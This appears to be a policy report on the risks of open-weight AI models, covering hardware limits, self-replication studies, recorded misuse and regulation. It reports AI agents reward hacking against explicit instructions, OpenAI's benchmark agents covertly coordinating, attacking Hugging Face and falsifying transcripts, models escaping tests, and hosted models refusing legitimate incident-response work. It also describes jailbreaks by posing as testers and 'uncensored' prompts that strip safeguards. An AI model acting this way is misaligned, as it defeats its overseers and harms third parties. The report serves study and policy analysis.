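An operator who leaves an agent unsupervised relies on it to obey the limits in its instructions. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised in training, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking a rule the test depends on. It advises organisations to check how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

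Someone who checks only the results would miss the problem, since the answers were correct. The insurer might see that its claims agent had closed forty files overnight without learning that it had skipped a required check on half of them. Agents generally have this weakness, including those that use hosted models, as the attack on Hugging Face described below shows. But a local operator has to detect the skipped checks without a provider's help.

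### The hardware limit

The most capable open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is

M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and b is how many bits the file uses for each. Bansal, in *First Look*, gives GLM-5.2 as 753 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion.

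| Model | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces computation, but the whole model must still be in memory to run at a useful speed. Kimi K3's published file is about 1,560 GB, so loading it would fill twenty 80 GB graphics processors, and processing text would take more memory. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 processors, and that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

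Renting hardware avoids much of this. The eight accelerators that GLM-5.3 needs cost about $30 an hour to rent, as described earlier, and one copy of the weights can serve many agents at once. But renting also gives an outside company the power to stop the agent, which places it somewhere between hosted and local use. The cloud company knows who is paying and can end the rental, though it does not normally read what the model writes, so it has little chance of noticing when it should intervene. An operator who loses one server can also load the same weights onto another company's.

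Smaller models can run without an outsider's involvement, but they are less capable. On a widely used index of general capability, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The usual estimate of a four-month lag therefore understates how far behind a private user with modest equipment is. This lag won't protect anyone for long, because small models are improving too. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits per parameter, the model would need about 160 GB of memory, and a small company could buy hardware with that much. Flash has already built a working exploit with little human help.

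### Can an agent copy itself?

If an agent could copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running, even its operator might be unable to stop it. The agent would have to obtain its weights, find a machine large enough to run the model, start it there, and keep it running despite people's attempts to shut it down.

Open-weight models have completed the easier part of self-replication in controlled tests. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, when told to replicate, produced a separate, running copy in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The experiment supports a much weaker claim than the one in the title. The agents had access to their own weights and to hardware that could run them, and nobody tried to stop them, so the task was close to a software installation.

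*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into 20 kinds of task, including those that would be hard outside a laboratory. The best performer was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model. Given ten tries, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and at the hardest versions of 9. The models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

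Those models are now old, and current ones would surely do better. But surviving in the wild takes much more than succeeding at separate tasks. A copy has to pay for its computing power every hour, get through each company's checks, and recover when an administrator finds it, and neither study tested whether a model could do all this.

An agent built on a model with published weights does not need to steal them to copy itself, because it can download them like anyone else. The remaining obstacle is size. Kimi K3's file would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and the model would then need a machine whose owner is likely to notice the loss. A small model could spread to many more machines but would be worse at staying hidden on them. These limits make an escaped open-weight agent less likely today than the laboratory results alone suggest, but they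 weaken each time a small model catches up with an older large one.

### When OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents acting without permission involved models that no outsider could download. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

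In early July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that a service they all used to install software could carry messages between them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent began organising the others and gave out hundreds of assignments.

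Around 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. By then they had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

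OpenAI had the weights, the machines and the logs, and could have stopped every agent at any moment, but it did not do so in time. According to its technical report on the incident, it discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had wound down by then, after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended. Large parts of two batches with different start times stopped together, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could as easily have been a technical fault as a decision, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's power to intervene ended the attack.

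That power did matter afterwards. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI moved to contain the agents, paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI could also give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, and there was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Still, they could reconstruct who had organised the attack and why. If a private operator had run the same agents on open weights, Hugging Face might have had only the traces on its own servers.

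The comparison is complicated because OpenAI was running its own models on its own machines for its own purposes, with no separate provider supervising it. In that respect, it was much like a local operator. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well providers supervise their customers, but rather good evidence that being able to shut a model down is not enough, because the operator also has to notice the problem in time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

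Reports of open-weight agents doing anything comparable are scarce. The Straits Times cites a Reuters review from September that found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. The review found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operator's control. Some may have escaped test environments, however. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says that independent security researchers, among others, have reported such escapes, and links to an article about Kimi K3. The lack of worse cases is at most mildly reassuring, because a private operator whose agent went wrong would have no duty to tell anyone and might not have the logs needed to find out.

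An insurer running GLM-5.3 on its own server would be in OpenAI's position with a far smaller staff. It could cut off its claims agent in seconds. But if the agent started sending letters on a Saturday morning that it shouldn't send, it might well continue until a clerk opened the outbox on Monday.

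## What misuse has been recorded, and how much do unguarded models add?

Most of the well-documented misuse of AI has involved hosted models with their safeguards on. That is weak evidence about how often people misuse local models, because providers can monitor their own services but nobody can monitor a private machine. It is even harder to tell how much an unguarded model adds to what an attacker could already do. AI has clearly sped up some hacking campaigns, but in a randomised laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave beginners in biology no clear advantage.

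### Attacks that used hosted models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security company testing defences. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's reported findings sometimes included credentials that didn't work.

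Claude's refusals failed, but Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign and the company banned the accounts.

Anthropic has since found many other attackers working in a similar way. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. In another, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and took students' personal data from an education company.

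Several of the attackers avoided account checks by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

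An attacker with a stolen key looks like an honest customer, so the provider has to recognise the misuse from the requests. If someone stole a key from the insurer in the earlier examples, Anthropic might block the insurer along with the attacker.

Some malware also contacts a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using such malware in real operations. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) adds that some of it requested new code from Google's Gemini models. Google can cut this malware off by closing the account it uses, as any provider can with an agent that relies on its hosted model.

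### Attacks that used open-weight models

Confirmed attacks with open-weight models are fewer, and one of the best-known used a model hosted online rather than a local one. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. LameHug used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands, but it reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so its access could still be cut off.

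PromptLock is a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University. The security company ESET found it on a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and in August 2025 announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The researchers then explained that it was theirs. PromptLock used the smaller gpt-oss model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. It is good evidence that someone could build ransomware with a locally run model, but it doesn't show that a criminal had done so.

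Attackers have also tried to use models running on other people's computers. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed someone using a misconfigured Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool used the model to decide what to do at every stage, from scanning a target to attempting a break-in. Sysdig could reconstruct the tool's design because the tool sent its full instructions with every request. Zenity Labs, which researches the security of AI agents, reports similar attempts. Its sensors blocked one that was aimed at a real target. In March, someone else connected an exposed server to a kit of more than 150 hacking tools.

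These attackers were visible because they were using someone else's machine. An attacker running the same tool on their own hardware would have sent nothing through a server that Sysdig or Zenity could monitor.

Criminals are interested in the newer open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2 was released, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Such posts are better evidence of what criminals want to do than of what they have done. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions to Axios, also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found so far were not very good.

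### How many model servers are open to strangers?

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by the security company SentinelOne, gives the best count of exposed servers like the one Sysdig observed. Over 293 days, SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama in a way that let outsiders reach it. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can expose it to the internet by changing one setting.

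The total overstates how many servers were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 (13% of the total) accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Many of the models were also small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, far below GLM-5.3. A model that size could help a criminal write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, but it would be much less useful for developing exploits.

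Nearly half the servers advertised that their models could use tools. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger might be able to make the model run code or retrieve the owner's private documents.

Vicens reported for Reuters, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that the researchers had found hundreds of models with their guardrails explicitly removed. SentinelOne itself counted at least 201 servers with a standard "uncensored" system prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safeguards. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so these models were not necessarily abliterated and might still have refused some requests.

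The 201 servers are about 0.1% of the total. The true number is probably higher than 201, because the researchers could see the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity, a broader category than prompts that switch off safeguards.

A scan can show that a server accepts requests from strangers, but not that a criminal has used it, so none of these figures is a count of crimes. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using this computing power for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", but his company's publication mostly describes what attackers could do with the servers. The scans would also miss a careful criminal's own machine, because it would not accept requests from the internet.

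### Operations that used several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting attackers who appeared to use more than one model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had previously disrupted a group that Anthropic had recently reported.

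The case most like the divided tasks in the laboratory experiments involved a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the preparation but could not control what happened afterwards. In most of the other cases, attackers seem to have used several models much as a business would, choosing whichever suited each stage.

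OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from the same user described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

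The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, but it is unclear whether a local model was used instead. The user already had a six-part plan when asking for help, and the staff could have carried it out themselves. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had engaged with them, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. The case is stronger evidence that providers can see little of how local models are used, because OpenAI learned of these models only when the user brought reports about them to ChatGPT.

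Customers can also unknowingly use a different model from the one they paid for. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model and stole their account credentials. A business that used this service in its pipeline would not know which model's refusals applied to its requests, or whether anyone was filtering them.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

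Providers that host models can search their logs for misuse. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Z.ai could not do the same for people who had downloaded GLM-5.3.

Suppose that 100 attackers use hosted models and another 100 use local ones, and that investigators discover half of the hosted cases but only 5% of the local ones. The published record would contain 50 hosted cases and five local ones, so attackers would seem to prefer hosted models by ten to one even though equal numbers used each.

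Victims can't easily correct this, because they may not know what kind of model was used in the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, its staff could not tell whether the agents were using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The agents were OpenAI's own, but Hugging Face could not tell that from the activity on its servers.

Even the hosted cases are unrepresentative, because Anthropic chose them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found. They probably make attackers look more capable than most are. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat unverifiable claims by Anthropic. The objection is reasonable where only Anthropic has the transcripts. But some of the activity left traces elsewhere, such as the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, which Microsoft described two months before Anthropic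 did.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks AI use in terrorism, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll covers the attacks as a whole and does not show that any of them would have failed without AI.

Evidence from arrests and prosecutions arrives months or years late and covers only the cases that lead to charges. Police can ask a provider for a suspect's chatbot history, but a local model's history may have been stored only on a disk that the suspect has since wiped. The tracker therefore probably misses some cases, and local models are probably underrepresented among those it includes.

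### What would count as added risk?

Uplift depends on what else a person could use. Let p₀ be an attacker's chance of success with web searches and ordinary tools, p₁ the chance with a hosted model and its safeguards, and p₂ the chance with an unguarded model. Then:

uplift from the unguarded model = p₂ − p₀

uplift from the lack of safeguards = p₂ − p₁

Suppose the chances are 10% with no AI, 14% with the hosted model (p₁) and 15% with the unguarded model (p₂). The unguarded model adds five percentage points compared with having no AI, but only one of those points comes from the lack of safeguards. If the hosted model's safeguards had kept p₁ at 10%, the lack of safeguards would account for all five points. p₂ − p₁ could be negative if the hosted model was much more capable and its safeguards were easy to get around.

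Anthropic's hacking cases suggest that p₁ is often well above p₀, since attackers got a great deal of help from Claude with its safeguards on. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But skilled criminals could also move quickly before AI, and these cases have no comparison group, so we can't use them to reliably estimate the difference. An unguarded model would also let an attacker continue after Anthropic would have banned the account.

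### The case for a small effect

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that AI can make terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple tools that are easy to obtain. Another common argument is that a determined person could find the same information with a search engine.

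The published cases mostly fit this view. OpenAI mainly saw attackers using ChatGPT to improve their existing tactics. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes attackers becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In influence operations, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI. An unguarded model would therefore do little for a propagandist who mainly lacks an audience.

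However, efficiency can matter a lot in crime. A fraud that takes too much work to attempt against one victim may become profitable when a model can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Defenders also benefit from this efficiency, which is one of the main arguments for keeping open-weight models available.

### The case for a larger effect

Tech Against Terrorism accepts that terrorists prefer simple and accessible tools, but argues that a stripped model on private hardware is one. It requires no account, and no provider can read the conversation or end it. The hardware limit described in the previous section weakens this argument. Someone without that hardware could use an online service that offers abliterated models, but would then have to trust its operator with the conversation.

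Tech Against Terrorism also argues that comparing a model with a search engine leaves out coaching. Over weeks of conversation, a model could correct someone's mistakes, help them choose a target and encourage them when they hesitated. Each answer might add very little, but the effects could accumulate. This is plausible, particularly for someone who has nobody else to ask. Only a hosted provider would have a chance of noticing the pattern. The organisation's pilot used single questions, so it did not test for this effect.

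Lower cost is a more concrete reason to expect uplift. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could use it to build their own versions of malicious AI tools they would otherwise buy from other criminals. The saving is smaller for attackers who steal API keys, since their victims pay for the computing power.

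### What the uplift studies found

In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tested the objection that people could find the same information with a search engine. For each prompt, an automated system collected from the web what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Evaluators then judged how much the model's answer added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Nine gave answers that the evaluators considered both accurate and usable.

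This is evidence against the claim that models only repeat what a search would find. But a model was counted if it gave just one such answer, and the pilot gave each model about 90 prompts. The evaluators also judged the text without testing whether a beginner could have acted on it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical ability directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one with access to AI models and one with only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

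These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

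The trial therefore makes it unlikely that those models give novices an enormous advantage, but their effect could be anything from slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their chance of success. This does not contradict Tech Against Terrorism's findings, because a person can have accurate instructions and still lack the practical skill to follow them. Someone with laboratory training might benefit more. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result can't rule out a larger effect from current ones.

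Neither study separately measured how much more a model helps people when it lacks safeguards. To do that, researchers would have to compare a group using a hosted model with its safeguards on to a group using an unguarded model, ideally with a third group using only the internet. Without that comparison, a finding that AI helps novices would not show how much of the help safeguards could have prevented.

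Hacking has fewer practical barriers than biology because an attacker can test code immediately. The biology trial is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk of cyber attacks using GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

### When refusals hinder defenders

Safeguards can hinder the people trying to stop an attacker, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they had refused a large part of the work.

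The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, work out the sequence of the attack, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. The company later said, in an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the attackers' encrypted code.

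OpenAI supports part of this account, saying that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and using its own open-source models to reconstruct it when the two companies made contact.

The refusals evidently delayed the work, but Hugging Face does not say by how long. It had the engineers and hardware to switch to a large local model, but a small company or a hospital might not have them. Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus would have helped little here, since both models refused much of the work.

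Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, with its trained refusals in place. The case is therefore a good argument for letting defenders use open-weight models, but a weak one for distributing models with their refusals removed. The standard GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, so a defender would often not need to remove its refusals.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. A hosted provider could also approve incident responders in advance, which would help organisations without suitable hardware. But those organisations would still have to send the attack data to an outside company. Hugging Face kept the logs, and the credentials they referred to, on its own servers.

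## Who can restore safeguards to a mixed pipeline, and who must?

Several parties could restore some of the safeguards that a model loses when people download it, but the law seldom requires them to. EU law places its main duties on the model's developer, which loses most of its control after publishing the weights. The business that builds an application can do the most to safeguard a mixed pipeline, because only it can see all the parts, but it often has no specific duty to do so.

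The table sets out what each party can see and do once a model's weights are public.

| Party | What it can see | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | Download counts, altered versions that people share, traffic to its own service | Publish a safer version, enforce its licence |
| Distribution platform | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts | Remove or restrict the files it hosts |
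| Inference provider | Customers' accounts and their requests | Filter, log and ban |
| Application developer | Every request, refusal and fallback in its pipeline | Screen requests before any model receives them, stop a refused request |
| Hosted provider | Its own share of the traffic | Filter, ban, withdraw its own model |
| The state | What companies report and what its own testers find | Give orders to companies within its reach |

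### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

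KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. The delay did not make the refusals hard to remove, since modified versions were online within days of the release. It may have been more useful for giving defenders a head start. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. If defenders fix some of these flaws before the release, attackers with the same model have fewer to exploit. But two weeks is very little time to write fixes for widely used software and get people to install them.

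Z.ai also added a condition to the licence. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the IT company noze, the condition applies to businesses that sell access to the model or let customers fine-tune it. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

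This condition could apply to the largest cloud companies. It does not cover smaller inference providers, including the service described earlier that sells access to an abliterated GLM-5.3. It also exempts finished products with the model built in and software that only relays requests to a model on someone else's servers, so most pipelines fall outside it. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, has an MIT licence with no such condition. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the larger model.

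A licence's effect also depends on enforcement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A licensor would have to discover a breach before acting on it, and a model on a private machine sends the licensor no information.

### Which models Hugging Face removes

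A distribution platform can't see how people use a model, but it can make the model harder to find. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026) reports that in early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same creator's other models with safeguards removed stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. A different uploader's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity and tested on writing ransomware, also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and not the others.

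The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but abliteration suppresses refusals on every subject. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool mentioned earlier, says that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". If the platform enforces the policy mainly by checking names and descriptions, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander name, without making the weights any less dangerous.

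Hugging Face has a clearer case for removing a file when it attacks the person who downloads it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a counterfeit OpenAI model that installed software to steal passwords and other data. By the time Hugging Face disabled it, the page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though attackers probably inflated that number. The platform can remove a file when it wants to, but a popular file can spread widely first.

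A stricter rule could require anyone who uploads a version of one of the most capable models without its safeguards to limit downloads to people who identify themselves. Security researchers would keep access, and casual users would lose the easiest way to get the files. Determined users would get them elsewhere, for example over BitTorrent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and mass distribution. I think he is right, because many people who lack the skill or money for abliteration could use a ready-made download.

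### Companies that run the models

Inference providers can filter, log and ban, but there is little public evidence of how many do. A company that only rents out machines is less able to do these things because it does not normally read the requests.

The application developer can fix the gaps in safeguards between models. The insurer could put one guard in front of both its models, give each user a separate identifier, and place controls on its agent's tools, as described earlier. It could also treat a refusal on safety grounds as final unless a clerk decides otherwise. The insurer can do all this without help from Z.ai, Hugging Face or Anthropic, but the measures depend on an honest operator. A duty on application developers would therefore mostly reduce accidents and misuse by outsiders.

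The hosted provider, which cannot see the rest of the pipeline, could ask large business customers which models they use as backups and what happens after a refusal. A dishonest customer would lie, but the question might alert an honest one that had never checked its routing software's default settings.

### When the US government suspended Fable 5

A state can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department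 had sent the letter.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its account.

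Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips to China, but it had never used them so broadly.

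Later that month, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the department reserved the right to impose licensing again.

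According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian account of the suspension, developers' requests to Fable 5 also stopped working, and Anthropic advised developers to switch to other models. Some routing software, as described earlier, tries the next model on a list after any error. An application set up this way would have moved its traffic automatically, possibly to an open-weight model with no filters. A government that withdraws one hosted model can therefore unintentionally weaken the safeguards in some pipelines.

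No such order could suspend GLM-5.3. The government could tell American platforms to delist the model and American companies to stop serving it, which would inconvenience many users. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Some of those downloads were probably repeats by automated systems, but any surviving copy can supply new users.

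### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public. Developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this requirement.

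The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls in this category, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must test it against attack, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer of open weights can do most of the testing, but it can learn of an incident on a private machine only if someone reports it.

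The licence condition that Z.ai added for safety could disqualify GLM-5.3 from the waiver. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence restricts use according to the scale of the user, and the condition's $10 billion revenue threshold looks like such a restriction. GLM-5.3-Flash would keep the waiver unless the Commission finds that it poses a systemic risk.

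A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, details the developers' duties. Özcan and colleagues note that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the models. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model under the Act, but recalling an open-weight model would not remove copies already downloaded.

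People who modify a model usually escape these duties. The guidelines treat a modifier as the developer of a new model only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴. Vonk's figure for abliterating GLM-5.3 was 2,200 hours of GPU time. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second without a pause, this comes to

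2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

or about one four-hundredth of the threshold. A rule based on computation catches someone who builds a substantially new model and misses someone who cheaply removes the refusals from an old one.

The duties of companies that build applications depend on what the application is used for. A system for a "high-risk" purpose needs risk management, logging and human oversight, whichever model it contains. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of car insurance claims, so the insurer's claims agent would probably need none of these. If the agent talks to customers directly, the insurer must make sure they know it is a machine. The Act has no category for companies that only serve somebody else's model, which leaves inference providers with few clear duties.

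### Rules elsewhere

American federal policy relies mostly on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to create classified tests of cyber ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the framework is voluntary, it does not require developers in the United States or China to withhold open weights. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to shut down Fable 5, so hosted providers faced far harsher treatment than the written policy suggested. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering rules for open-weight models.

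China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected dangerous abilities. Z.ai's delay was therefore more cautious than the measures seem to have required. Özcan and colleagues expected a UK bill on advanced AI in 2025, but the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed none. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes its findings, which inform other parties' decisions but are not binding.

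### Proposals for release and testing

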